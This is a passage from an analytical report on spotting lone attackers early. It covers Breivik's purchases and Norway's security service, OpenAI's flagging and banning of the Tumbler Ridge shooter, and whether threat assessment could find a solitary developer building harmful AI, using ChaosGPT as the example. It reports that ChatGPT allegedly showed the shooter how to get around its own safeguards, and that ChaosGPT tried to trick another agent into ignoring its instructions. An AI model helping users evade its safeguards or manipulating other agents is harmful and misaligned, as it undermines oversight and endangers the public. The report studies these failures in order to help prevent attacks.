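PST maintains that a prompt check would have made no difference. For its review, it reconstructed what a search in December 2010 would have found. Of the 41 people, 20 appeared in police registers. Thirteen owned guns, and two had entries connected with explosives. Breivik had two rifles, an old fine for graffiti and a conviction for riding a moped while drunk. Officers would have looked harder at fewer than ten people, and not at him. Unlike most of the others, he was active on political websites, but many people on those sites wrote more extreme things.

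The commission thought PST had assumed it would work as usual. If officers had combined customs, postal and payment records, they could have found that Breivik had also bought protective gear and a gun part and, in the following months, that he had acquired a pistol. Together with the rifles and his political posts, this might have justified keeping him under review. PST could enter a person in its intelligence register for four months while it tested a suspicion, but had to delete the entry if nothing supported the suspicion. Without new information, an entry made in early December would have lapsed in early April, before he started making the bomb on a rented farm.

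PST and the commission also disagreed about whether a visit would have helped. PST believed that Breivik, who was living with his mother that winter, would have seemed unremarkable, and that officers would have been more likely to discover the plan by visiting the farm later. The commission pointed out that PST had not considered whether a visit might have changed his mind. Writing about the years up to 2006, Breivik said he did not know whether he would ever carry out an attack, since it "simply seems too radical". Nobody can know whether a visit four years later would have revived that doubt.

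PST is probably right on the narrow question, since nothing on the list of 3 December singled Breivik out. But it was judging itself, and its review does not mention the email of 6 December, which conveyed the worries of two other agencies. The 22 July Commission did not suspect PST of deliberately hiding the email. The *22 July Gjorv Commission Report Summary in English* states that with better working methods PST could have become aware of Breivik, but that the commission had no grounds for saying PST could and should have averted the attacks.

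### Purchases as an early signal

A careful planner can wait until the last day to explain himself, but he has to obtain what he needs well before then, so his purchases may be the useful early signal. PST received Breivik's name more than seven months before the attacks, but he released his compendium only hours before them. Daniel Park allegedly began buying chemicals more than two years before the Palm Springs bombing.

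One attacker among 41 names is also a far higher proportion than anyone could expect in an online forum. But people study this list only because Breivik was on it, and customs sent PST other lists of buyers that winter that did not include him. PST's work after the attacks gives a fairer idea of what such records contain. Its officers decided to contact 139 people, mostly on the basis of information about companies Breivik had dealt with. Twelve of them caused some concern:

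- Five were interested in fireworks and similar hobbies.
- Two were mentally unstable, and one of these was in a psychiatric hospital.
- One was producing drugs, and another had imported large quantities for a business.
- One was interested in fireworks and possibly held far-right views.
- Two drew particular attention because officers suspected them of buying chemicals for explosives. Police arrested one of them.

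Both people in the last group had been on the December 2010 customs list, so it was worth checking, even though most people on it were harmless and a check might have missed Breivik.

Purchases are hard to use as warning signs, mainly because they show what a person could do, not what he wants to do. Norway's security service, PST, had always started with intent and looked at a person's means only when it already had a case. Starting with purchases would require it to keep records on many people who had bought something legal, and it doubted that this would be either fair to them or effective. The approach would not work for fertilizer, which thousands of farmers buy every spring.

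PST preferred to rely on the judgment of sellers. It already visited exporters of sensitive goods to explain what to look out for, and it could have asked suppliers of farm products to report customers who seemed odd. PST thought that if it had done so, Breivik's purchases in May 2011 might well have led to a report and then a visit to the farm. This is conjecture, because PST did not examine whether any seller had doubts about him. PST also thought the whole chain of events needed to stop him was unrealistic. Still, a seller who has met the customer knows things that a payment register does not record, and seller reports would probably produce fewer false alarms than a list of everyone who bought the product.

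Confidentiality rules can also make it hard for officials to share what they notice. The 22 July Commission found that a customs officer who discovered something disturbing in a traveler's luggage needed stronger grounds for suspicion to tell PST than PST needed to plant a listening device for preventive purposes. The Commission considered this inconsistent and asked for a review of the rules.

Even with good sharing, records help only if the planner buys something that stands out. In 17 years no purchase led investigators to Kaczynski.

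### Publishing when it is too late

Both men badly wanted readers. Kaczynski offered to stop bombing in exchange for publication, and Breivik largely blamed the media for his attacks because they had not published his opinions. An attacker who wants to be understood but also wants to succeed has a reason to publish at the last moment. Breivik did so, and several less capable attackers did something similar. Pekka-Eric Auvinen posted his manifesto shortly before the Jokela shooting, and Guy Bartkus uploaded his recording at about the time his bomb went off.

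Kaczynski published his manifesto after 16 bombs, but its publication still led to his arrest while he was preparing another, because a reader who knew him well recognized the writing. A late text can therefore help police catch someone who attacks repeatedly. It is much less useful against someone who plans one large attack, unless he names the place and leaves police enough time to get there.

It is unclear how far these two cases apply to someone who hopes to end humanity. Kaczynski and Breivik expected people to read their writings afterwards. Someone who expected no survivors would have no later readers, so he might explain himself to nobody, or he might publish early to win supporters. The two cases give no evidence about which is more likely.

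### Most lone attackers are less careful

Kaczynski and Breivik are famous partly because they were so unusual. Schuurman and colleagues (2018) studied 55 lone-actor terrorists and concluded that most were poor at keeping their plans secret. They typically gave away their motives or abilities months or even years before an attack, and most had social ties that helped sustain their motivation. Several other studies also found high rates of leakage, although samples with many foiled plots may exaggerate those rates.

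A later Norwegian case is closer to this pattern. In August 2019 Philip Manshaus set out with weapons and a camera to kill as many Muslims as he could in Bærum, near Oslo. According to the Norwegian police, a worried citizen had contacted PST about his extreme views in the summer of 2018. The tip did not prevent the attack, but it gave PST a man's name about a year in advance, which is a much better starting point than a list of 41 small payments.

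Careful attackers are rare, but they still matter because one of them may kill so many people. Stopping nine careless attackers who would each have killed five people would save 45 lives, fewer than the number of people Breivik killed in an afternoon. It is unclear, though, whether careful attackers are generally deadlier. In Peterson and colleagues' study, shooters known to have leaked their plans killed more people on average than those not known to have done so.

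Kaczynski and Breivik each had a relative who knew what he believed but apparently not what he was doing. David Kaczynski knew his brother's ideas, and Breivik's mother heard about his politics constantly. If a mother asks for help with a son who talks of nothing but politics, an assessor should therefore ask her what he has been buying and where he spends his time, as well as what he says.

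## Signals given to a chatbot: OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting, 2026

Neither Ted Kaczynski nor Anders Breivik is known to have told anyone what he was planning. An equally solitary attacker today might still type part of a plan into a chatbot, and the company that runs it may notice. In June 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, noticed that a user in British Columbia was writing about gun violence. It closed her account but did not tell the police, and about eight months later she killed eight people.

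### The shooting and the closed account

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, shot and killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town of fewer than 3,000 people. She then drove to her former secondary school, where she killed five students and an education assistant before killing herself. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA man arrested for assisting in deadly B.C., Canada school shooting* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured. According to the RCMP (2026), Canada's national police force, officers reached the school within two minutes of the first call, so a faster response could have made very little difference.

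Pro-extinction views are not known to have played any part in the attack. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026) reported that the motive was unclear, and the RCMP has not announced one since. An FBI complaint made public in October describes the shooter as angry, suicidal and feeling mistreated by others. This resembles the personal grievances of other school shooters more than any theory about suffering.

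OpenAI disclosed the closed account ten days after the shooting, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. Automated monitoring had flagged the account for possible "furtherance of violent activities", and the company had considered telling the RCMP. Its policy was to refer users to police only if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It found no credible or imminent planning, so it only banned her. Seal (2026), in *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack*, relays the *Journal*'s account from unnamed sources, who said she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. They also said about a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to call the police. British Columbia has since alleged in a lawsuit that the safety team recommended calling the police and that leaders,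 including the chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled the team.

Outsiders could not check OpenAI's judgment at the time because the company had not shared the conversations with the public or the Canadian government, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. In September 2026, an American journalist revealed some of the conversations. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that the journalist found the chatbot had taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards.

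The ban also failed to keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT, because she had a second account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had a system for catching banned users who return. But OpenAI found her second account only after her name became public.

### Who else had a warning

OpenAI had one piece of the evidence, and several other people and organizations had the rest. The entry about the online friend is an allegation.

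| When | Signal | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to spring 2025 | Repeated mental health calls, the last about self-harm | Police and health services |
| In the two years before the attack | Police seize guns from the home and later return them to their lawful owner | Police and family |
| June 2025 | Writes about gun violence on ChatGPT over several days | OpenAI |
| From about August 2025 | Discusses a mass shooting in private messages | An online friend |
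| From about September 2025 | Posts pictures of guns on a forum devoted to gore | Readers of the forum |
| Date unclear | Makes a game on the platform Roblox that simulates a mass shooting | Players and Roblox |

The friend was James Cody Bryant, 30, of Bellingham in Washington State. FBI agents arrested Bryant on 6 October 2026 on a charge of conspiracy to murder people in a foreign country. The case has not yet gone to trial. According to KSL's *US resident arrested in connection with Canada's Tumbler Ridge school shooting*, the two met on a video chat site three years before the attack. Bryant allegedly sent her a little over $100 and agreed to broadcast the shooting, but refused to send weapons. The complaint also alleges that in January she asked whether Bryant would report her if she attacked her old school, and that Bryant promised not to. The Canadian Press' *FBI describes arrest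 of Tumbler Ridge conspiracy suspect* quotes an FBI official as saying that Bryant did not feel criminally culpable, having taken no direct part in the killings.

If the allegations are true, this was leakage in the narrow sense, and it went to a sympathizer, like most of the leakage in Rose and Morrison's study. FOX 13 Seattle dates the first conversations about a shooting to around August 2025, about two months after OpenAI closed the account. The company therefore had a warning before she is known to have told any person of a plan, but it was vaguer than the one Bryant received.

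### From an automated flag to a call to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published that April, describes how the company now handles such a conversation:

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories, and tools that compare files with known prohibited ones.
2. A trained employee reads the flagged conversation along with the messages around it and the user's pattern of behavior over time, because software can misjudge intent.
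3. The employee dismisses the case, finds that the user has broken the rules, or passes it on for closer review. If the offense is serious enough, the company closes the account, tries to close the user's other accounts, and allows an appeal.
4. Staff investigate a small number of cases in more depth and rate the overall risk against set criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones.
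5. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people, the company notifies the police.

An automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's case, human reviewers examined it and OpenAI imposed a ban, but the case did not meet its test for referral to the police. OpenAI has since loosened that test. According to Al-Sibai in Futurism, its published position in 2025 was that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. In its April 2026 policy, the company commits to notifying the police. A risk can now count as imminent and credible even if the user does not mention the target, means and timing of an attack.

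O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account. But she wrote this sixteen days after the shooting, and almost any company would decide to refer an account whose owner it knew to be a killer. It would be more informative to count the other accounts that meet the new criteria and check how many of their owners were dangerous. This would provide the comparison group that most research on warning signs lacks. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for something close to this. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that he wanted Altman to have every message flagged in the past year reassessed for referral to the RCMP.

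### Why imminence is the wrong test for opening a case

OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly in June 2025. The attack was eight months away, and nothing made public so far shows that she had chosen a date or a place by then. A threat assessment team would still have opened a case, because it needs only a report of worrying behavior to do so. How near an attack seems determines how urgently the team acts and how far it may go. If the team opened cases only when an attack seemed imminent, it would have almost no time to help the person change course.

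OpenAI's reviewers can see the conversation and the account, but unlike the police, they cannot interview the user, call her mother or look up whether she has a gun. They therefore lack most of the information needed to judge whether a danger is imminent. It would make more sense to ask them whether the conversation is worrying enough for someone with access to the other facts to look at it.

In this case the other facts were in police files. A check of her name in June 2025 would have turned up the mental health calls and, depending on the date, the seized guns. Under Fein and Vossekuil's rule on weapons, the guns could have been a reason to presume a real threat. A relative has said that police returned the guns about a month before the shooting. With a report from OpenAI on file, an officer might have decided not to return them. This is hindsight, though, and whether any of the returned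 guns was used in the attack is disputed. The lawful owner was also entitled to ask for them back.

The size of the service is a good argument for keeping a high threshold. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Suppose that software flagged one user in 100,000 each week, and that reviewers passed a tenth of those cases to the police. These invented rates sound modest, but they would produce 900 reports a week, or about 47,000 a year. Nearly all the reports would concern novelists, angry teenagers and people with frightening thoughts they would never act on.

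A lower threshold would be workable only if a referral usually led to something milder than a visit. OpenAI seems to have assumed that it would not. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports that OpenAI defended its decision by saying that too much enforcement could distress a young person and their family, for example if officers arrived unannounced. That is a strong reason not to send officers to the door because of a chat, but a weaker reason not to let a trained officer spend ten minutes searching police records. Most cases could be closed after that search without the user ever hearing of it. OpenAI's promise of a direct contact with Canadian police would help if the contact is a threat assessment team rather than an emergency dispatcher.

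The ban was a poor substitute because it showed Van Rootselaar that the company had noticed her without making anyone responsible for finding out what was wrong. It also closed the account through which OpenAI could see whether she was getting worse. The company still had reason to impose the ban, since a ban can deny a would-be attacker help with planning. But if a user is dangerous enough to ban for violence, it is usually worth having someone else review the case too.

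### Whether a message to a machine is leakage

Suppose the dismissed bus driver types "I'm going to shoot the depot manager" into a chatbot instead of saying it to his brother. Leakage requires a third party, but a chatbot is not a person, and the driver may think of it as a diary or a search engine. If so, he does not believe he has told anyone, and his message resembles an entry in Pekka-Eric Auvinen's diary.

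It is more helpful to ask, as Meloy and his colleagues did about Breivik's compendium, whether anyone else could have known of the text before the violence. If the company's staff read flagged conversations, the driver's message passes that test, whether or not he thought it was private. If he typed the same words into a program that nobody monitors, they would fail it, as a private diary entry would.

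It is less clear whether Van Rootselaar's messages of June 2025 expressed an intent. They were publicly described as scenarios involving gun violence, which could mean a plan, a story or a fantasy. Charles Whitman's remark to his psychiatrist was ambiguous in the same way. The messages were leakage under O'Toole's looser definition, but whether they meet the narrow one depends on their wording, which OpenAI's reviewers saw.

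A message's value as evidence also depends on whether the user thinks anyone is listening. Some of what people leak to friends or strangers is bluster. There is less point in blustering to a machine, so a plain statement of intent to a chatbot might be more credible. But people who think they are alone also feel freer to fantasize, write fiction or test what the program will answer. Researchers would need to compare attackers' chats with equally violent chats by people who never attacked to find out which effect is stronger. Neither effect can be assumed for Van Rootselaar's second account, because the ban had shown her that OpenAI was watching.

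Assessors can partly avoid the question of whether chatbot messages count as leakage by using the other warning behaviors. A request for help with a weapon may be a sign of preparation whether or not anyone reads it, as Guy Bartkus's chatbot questions about explosions apparently were. The question is harder for researchers to avoid, because if some count chatbot messages as leakage and others do not, leakage rates will be even less comparable than they are now. The rates may also rise simply because police now recover conversations from people who would once have kept their thoughts to themselves.

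### Privacy and people in distress

Al-Sibai reported that many ChatGPT users were furious when they learned in 2025 that OpenAI scanned conversations and might pass some to the police. People tell a chatbot about their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts, often because they do not want to tell a person. To find one dangerous user, OpenAI has to scan everyone's conversations. This has the same weakness as screening a whole forum, and the conversations are also private.

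The company can reply that it already scans conversations and reads flagged ones to enforce its own rules, so a referral only means that someone else learns of a few of them. Therapists also make an exception to confidentiality for serious danger, and people still go to them. The comparison is imperfect because a therapist has met the patient and belongs to a profession whose duties courts and legislatures set. OpenAI wrote its own threshold and can change it at any time. The company did not answer when Global News asked exactly when it had loosened the rules.

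Soon after the shooting, Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, objected to the pressure for more referrals and argued for transparency instead in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026). Transparency would at least let people judge whether the threshold is reasonable, but the figures OpenAI publishes on government requests do not make that possible. Governments sent it 10 emergency requests for user data in the second half of 2025, and it disclosed data in response to one, according to its report for that period. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026. Officials initiated these requests, so the figures do not show how often the company approached the police. OpenAI does publish the number of reports it makes about child sexual exploitation, and in the same six months it sent 126,597 to the American clearinghouse that receives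 them. O'Leary's letter promised transparency about reports to law enforcement as well.

People in distress may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it may call the police. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave distress and privacy as reasons for avoiding too many referrals. In Peterson and colleagues' study, shooters who had been suicidal were more likely to have leaked their intent, so the people who stop confiding may include some of those whose warnings matter most. Their silence could endanger others as well as themselves, because a suicidal person who says nothing gets no help and nobody learns if he is also thinking of killing others.

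OpenAI refers users to the police for threats to other people, but gives those at risk of harming themselves crisis lines and encourages them to talk to someone they trust. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls that may alert parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress, without showing them the conversations. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar in June, when she was 17, before these controls existed. For adults, it announced a feature that lets users name a trusted contact for the company to notify.

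The separation is sensible, but it does not fit the many attackers who want to die as well as to kill, including Bartkus and apparently Van Rootselaar. A trusted contact also helps only if the user chooses well. If Van Rootselaar had named the friend in whom she allegedly confided, the notice would have gone to someone now accused of helping her. The best protection for people in distress is probably a clear public statement that the company will not call the police over suicidal thoughts, anger or violent fantasies alone, with published figures showing that it keeps to this.

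### Ministers, lawsuits and possible laws

Canadian ministers reacted within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Solomon summoned the company's executives to Ottawa on 24 February and was disappointed by what they offered. Justice Minister Sean Fraser warned that the government would impose changes if OpenAI did not make them quickly. The Logic reported that ministers were considering using two planned bills to do this, one on privacy and one on online harms. In the letter, which came two days after the meeting, O'Leary promised the direct police contact, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds. Solomon told BetaKit that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the promises.

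Seven of the victims' families sued OpenAI in April, according to KSL, and about thirty more suits followed in September. That month British Columbia also sued the company in California. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the province's allegations that OpenAI failed to warn the police and that, despite Altman's public apologies, it never delivered the safety reforms it had promised. The second allegation conflicts with OpenAI's account of its new procedures.

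California's *Tarasoff* ruling covers therapists, and a court would have to go well beyond it to hold that a chatbot company has a duty to warn the public. Even a therapist might not have had that duty here, since no public account of the June 2025 messages mentions an identifiable victim. The province's case may be stronger if it can prove that employees recognized the danger and their superiors overruled them, or that ChatGPT helped the shooter plan the attack.

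New legislation was still under discussion that autumn. On 25 September, British Columbia's attorney general said she had asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). A day later, Vennavally-Rao reported that the federal government thought the newly revealed conversations raised "serious questions" about OpenAI.

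A law that only punished companies for failing to report would push them to report almost everything, and police would have to find the few serious cases among tens of thousands. Lawmakers could instead require companies to publish their criteria for reporting and the number of referrals they make. They could also require companies to send worrying cases that are not emergencies to a trained team. That team would need rules on what it may look up and how soon it must delete the record of someone who turns out to be harmless. Such a law would apply only where a company runs the model and can see what people write to it.

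## Would the method find a solitary AI developer?

On 5 April 2023 a YouTube channel posted a video of ChaosGPT, an AI program that its anonymous user had told to destroy humanity. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, counted more than 119,000 views. The user was a solitary AI developer, meaning a person outside any company or laboratory who trains, modifies or runs AI systems alone. It is not publicly known whether he was sincere. If he was, he shared the extinctionist attackers' goal but chose a tool that nobody had in mind when designing threat assessment.

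### What ChaosGPT did

The user had adapted Auto-GPT, free software that breaks a goal into smaller tasks and has a language model work through them using the web and saved files. VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) quotes three of his goals, which were to "destroy humanity," "establish global dominance," and "attain immortality." He chose a "continuous" mode, which would run the program until it finished.

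ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It asked a second AI agent to research weapons, and when that agent replied that it worked only for peace, ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its instructions. This failed, and ChaosGPT went back to Google. It also tried to win followers on Twitter, where it wrote of human beings, "There is no doubt that we must eliminate them". When VICE reported on it, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

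An assessor who saw the video that week would first have had to decide whether it was leakage, which requires an intent to do harm. The video showed viewers that the user had given the program a goal of killing everyone, but typing a goal takes a few seconds and commits the user to nothing. He may have wanted an audience, or wanted to warn people about such software. The tweets are even weaker evidence, because the program wrote them.

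ChaosGPT's search found only a story about a bomb that no private person could obtain, so the assessor would have done better to presume its user harmless at first. This holds even though Fein and Vossekuil's rule on weapons might seem to support presuming that he was a real threat. The assessor would then have looked for evidence to the contrary, such as earlier violent writing, a recent loss, or a second project that the user had kept to himself. OpenAI could probably have helped to identify him. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the program used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API, which lets outside software use the company's models. If nothing worrying turned up, the assessor could have closed the case quickly.

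Closing the ChaosGPT user's case would have carried an unusual risk, however. A dismissed bus driver who has no gun in April is no more dangerous in October unless his conduct or his life has changed. The ChaosGPT user could have repeated the same instructions in October and been more dangerous only because a company had released a better model. Warning behaviors are changes in a person, so an assessor who relies on them could miss a risk that grows while the person stays the same. A sensible file would have included a note to review the case when much better agents became available.

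### Welcoming replacement and working for it

Some people who write about AI think it would be good, or at least acceptable, if AI systems eventually replaced humanity. They may expect such systems to be wiser or happier than people, or see no reason to favor their own species. This is a pro-extinction view, but it does not imply that anyone should kill. A person can hope that machines will replace humans after we die out peacefully over many generations, while working on AI for ordinary reasons.

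An assessor should treat an essay with this argument as a lawful opinion unless the writer adds that he is building a system to kill people. People who welcome replacement hope that minds will continue in another form, while efilists would presumably object to machines that could suffer. A search of efilist forums would therefore probably miss developers of this kind.

Other developers are merely careless. They might release a system without safeguards because they believe in openness or misjudge what it can do. Torres (2016) suggests in *Agential Risks* that far more people could cause a global catastrophe by accident than would cause one on purpose. Threat assessment doesn't help prevent accidents, because a careless person has no harmful intent to reveal.

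### Who would press the button

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written at length about people who might want everyone dead, imagines a world in which every person has access to a "doomsday button". Torres argues that most terrorists would not press it, because they want territory, power or a different society, and need living people for all of these. Anyone who pressed it would have to be willing to die and want everyone else to die.

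In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) names several kinds of people who might want to do so. Negative utilitarians, who hold that morality aims only to reduce suffering, might conclude that a world without people is best. Some religious believers think the world must be destroyed to be saved, and some environmental extremists want the biosphere rid of humans. Others, such as school shooters, have private motives, and Torres thinks this group could be the largest. Programmers who deliberately built a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would also count, even though the machine would do the killing.

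Torres believes that the two Columbine killers would probably have pressed the button. That is plausible, but the Finnish cases are a reason for caution. Pekka-Eric Auvinen wrote of an attack on humanity but told his family that he wanted to improve society. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026), a research review posted on an online forum, describes a similar puzzle about Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult talked constantly about the apocalypse, but a scholar who interviewed its members concluded that they expected to survive a nuclear war started by others and then hold power in Japan.

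An assessor therefore has to find out what a person who talks about the end of the world actually wants. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off a worldwide war, and causing human extinction. Ted Kaczynski wanted to destroy civilization but did not seek human extinction.

Nobody knows how many people would destroy humanity if they could. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, reason that among eight billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even at great personal sacrifice. He finds it plausible that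 more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy and could not be deterred from doing so. That would be more than 8,000 people worldwide, though the figure rests on a guess about how much people vary.

Pressing the button in the thought experiment takes no planning, practice, money or help, whereas real attackers need weeks or years to prepare, and other people notice some of it. Threat assessment depends on that preparation period. If AI ever made mass killing as easy as pressing a button, the period would almost disappear, and the only warning signs left would be the person's opinions and state of mind.

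### Why the method might still work

Several attackers who wanted to change or end the world, including James Lee, Guy Bartkus and Kaczynski, badly wanted others to know why. The ChaosGPT user published everything at once, though perhaps only because it was a stunt. A developer who considers human extinction a moral duty would probably want to explain his reasons too. He might wait until the last moment, as Anders Breivik did, but most lone attackers are less disciplined than Breivik.

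He would also have reasons to look for help. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that a group could cause harm on this scale much more easily than one person could. Most members would have to share the motive, and few people do. A developer who wanted partners would therefore have to describe his purpose to several people who might refuse, and any of them could report him. Daniel Park publicly asked antinatalists to join him in protests, which shows how such a search can look from outside. It can be hard to recognize as a warning sign, since what he asked for in public was lawful.

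Many developers use models that a company runs. ChaosGPT ran on such a model, and Bartkus used one to ask about explosives. Staff at the company can read flagged conversations and, under rules like those OpenAI adopted after Tumbler Ridge, refer some to the police. A person who asks a company's model for help in killing everyone therefore gives the company evidence of his intent, which it may notice.

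His family and friends might also notice a change. Meloy and Rahman (2025), in *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs and Targeted Violence*, report that fixation precedes 80 percent of targeted attacks. If a man stopped seeing friends, lost his job and talked about nothing but ending humanity, his family would worry even if he were writing software rather than making bombs.

The method would work best against someone who used AI only as an adviser for a conventional attack. He would still need materials, somewhere to work and a target, so sellers, neighbors and relatives would have the same chances to notice as they had with Bartkus. On present evidence, this is the more likely danger. FJehn observes that efilists seem to be "sticking with conventional weapons for the moment". A developer who wants the AI system itself to do the harm would be harder to find.

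### Why it might fail

A person who hoped that software would kill everyone might have no particular target, so he would not need to visit a clinic, photograph a school or follow a politician. There would also be no specific person to warn or protect, which would make the therapist's duty under *Tarasoff* hard to apply. He might have no date in mind either. Bartkus's posts about his own death were among the clearest signs before the Palm Springs bombing, but a developer who expected his project to take years would have no reason to say goodbye.

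His preparations would also look like ordinary programming. Bostrom, considering whether police could stop a person preparing an act of mass destruction, asks how long the preparation takes, how observable it is, and whether anyone can distinguish it from behavior that society does not want to prohibit. The third question is the hardest to answer for an AI developer. Two men experimenting with chemicals in a garage are unusual enough to justify a visit, but many people modify AI models at home, and an observer would need expertise to tell a dangerous project from a hobby. Even an expert might have to rely on what the developer had written about his aims.

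Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the maker's involvement. If he used one this way, no company could read his conversations, and they would be as private as Auvinen's diary.

Even if a friend heard a solitary developer say that he was building an AI to end humanity, the friend might never report it, because the remark sounds like a joke or a line from a film and it is unclear who would take the report. A police officer would ask what the developer had done, and the answer might be that he had run legal software on his own computer. The government institutes that test AI models study the models and do not investigate individuals. In Britain, a teacher could refer a pupil to Prevent, which no longer requires a clear ideology, but a Prevent officer would need technical advice to judge the report.

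No agency clearly takes reports about solitary AI developers, and this would be easier to fix than the other weaknesses. A police threat assessment team could accept them and call on someone who understands AI, much as it now calls on a psychiatrist. The adviser would judge whether the project could plausibly hurt anyone, while the team investigated the person in the usual way. Most cases would probably involve a joke, a novel or a person in distress.

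### The eight warning behaviors applied to a developer

No published study appears to have tested threat assessment on AI developers. FJehn's review discusses who might want to destroy the world and who has the means, but not whether threat assessment would find them. The ratings below are therefore this report's inferences from earlier attackers. They apply to a person who wants an AI system to do the killing, not to one who uses AI to plan a shooting or a bombing.

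| Warning behavior | How it might appear in a solitary developer | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation | Talks of little but ending humanity; work and friendships suffer | Survives |
| Identification | Sees himself as the agent of extinction or the servant of a future AI; admires earlier attackers | Survives |
| Leakage | Tells a friend or a forum that he is building a system to kill people | Survives, but listeners may not believe it |
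| Pathway | Reads research, modifies models, rents computers | Weakens, because harmless developers do the same |
| Energy burst | Works through the night for weeks | Weakens, because this is common among programmers and mostly out of sight |
| Last resort | Says that there is no other way to end suffering | Weakens, because he may have no deadline and write no farewell |
| Novel aggression | Commits a first act of violence to test himself | Mostly vanishes, because he never has to hurt anyone in person |
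| Directly communicated threat | Threatens humanity in general | Vanishes as a separate sign |

The last row follows from the definitions, which distinguish a direct threat from leakage by whether the target or a third party hears it. If the target is everyone, anyone who hears of the plan is an intended victim, so there are no third parties. Losing direct threats as a warning sign would matter little, since few attackers threaten their targets directly.

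The weakening of the pathway, energy burst and last resort signs matters more, because those three and identification separated attackers from other people of concern in Meloy and colleagues' comparison, while fixation and leakage did not. If the ratings in the table are right, assessors would still have the signs that usually bring someone to their attention, but would lose most of those that help them decide whether the person is dangerous. They would open cases on people who talk about ending humanity and then have trouble closing them.

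The assessor could partly make up for this by asking different questions. Has the developer tried to remove a model's refusal to help with violence, and did he say why? Has he moved from writing software to acquiring anything physical, or tried to break into other people's systems? Does he become angry or evasive when a friend asks what the project is for? No research supports these questions. The first would also produce false alarms, because security researchers and hobbyists remove such safeguards for harmless reasons.

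### What one person can do in late 2026

ChaosGPT failed partly because GPT-3.5 was a weak model, and a person working alone can now use much better ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

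The gap is wider in some fields. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model for hacking and other cyber tasks in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Both figures may understate the difference. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same is true of Epoch's index, the average lag is closer to eight months than four. The AI research newsletter Interconnects objects that such indices test models in simple, standardized setups rather than in the coding software where people use them.

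Industry analysts who looked at practical use were more impressed. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in August that GLM 5.3 and another open-weight model, Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind most of the recent growth of the American company Anthropic. They contrasted these models with DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025, which was famous but which they thought nobody used for economically valuable work.

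Whichever estimate is right, someone who repeated the ChaosGPT experiment in late 2026 could run a far more capable agent than GPT-3.5 without any company monitoring it. The experiment's failure in 2023 is therefore poor evidence about what would happen now. A solitary developer could not train a leading model from scratch because, as FJehn notes, that takes large amounts of electricity and computing power, which only a few companies have. He could at most modify and run a model that one of those companies had released.

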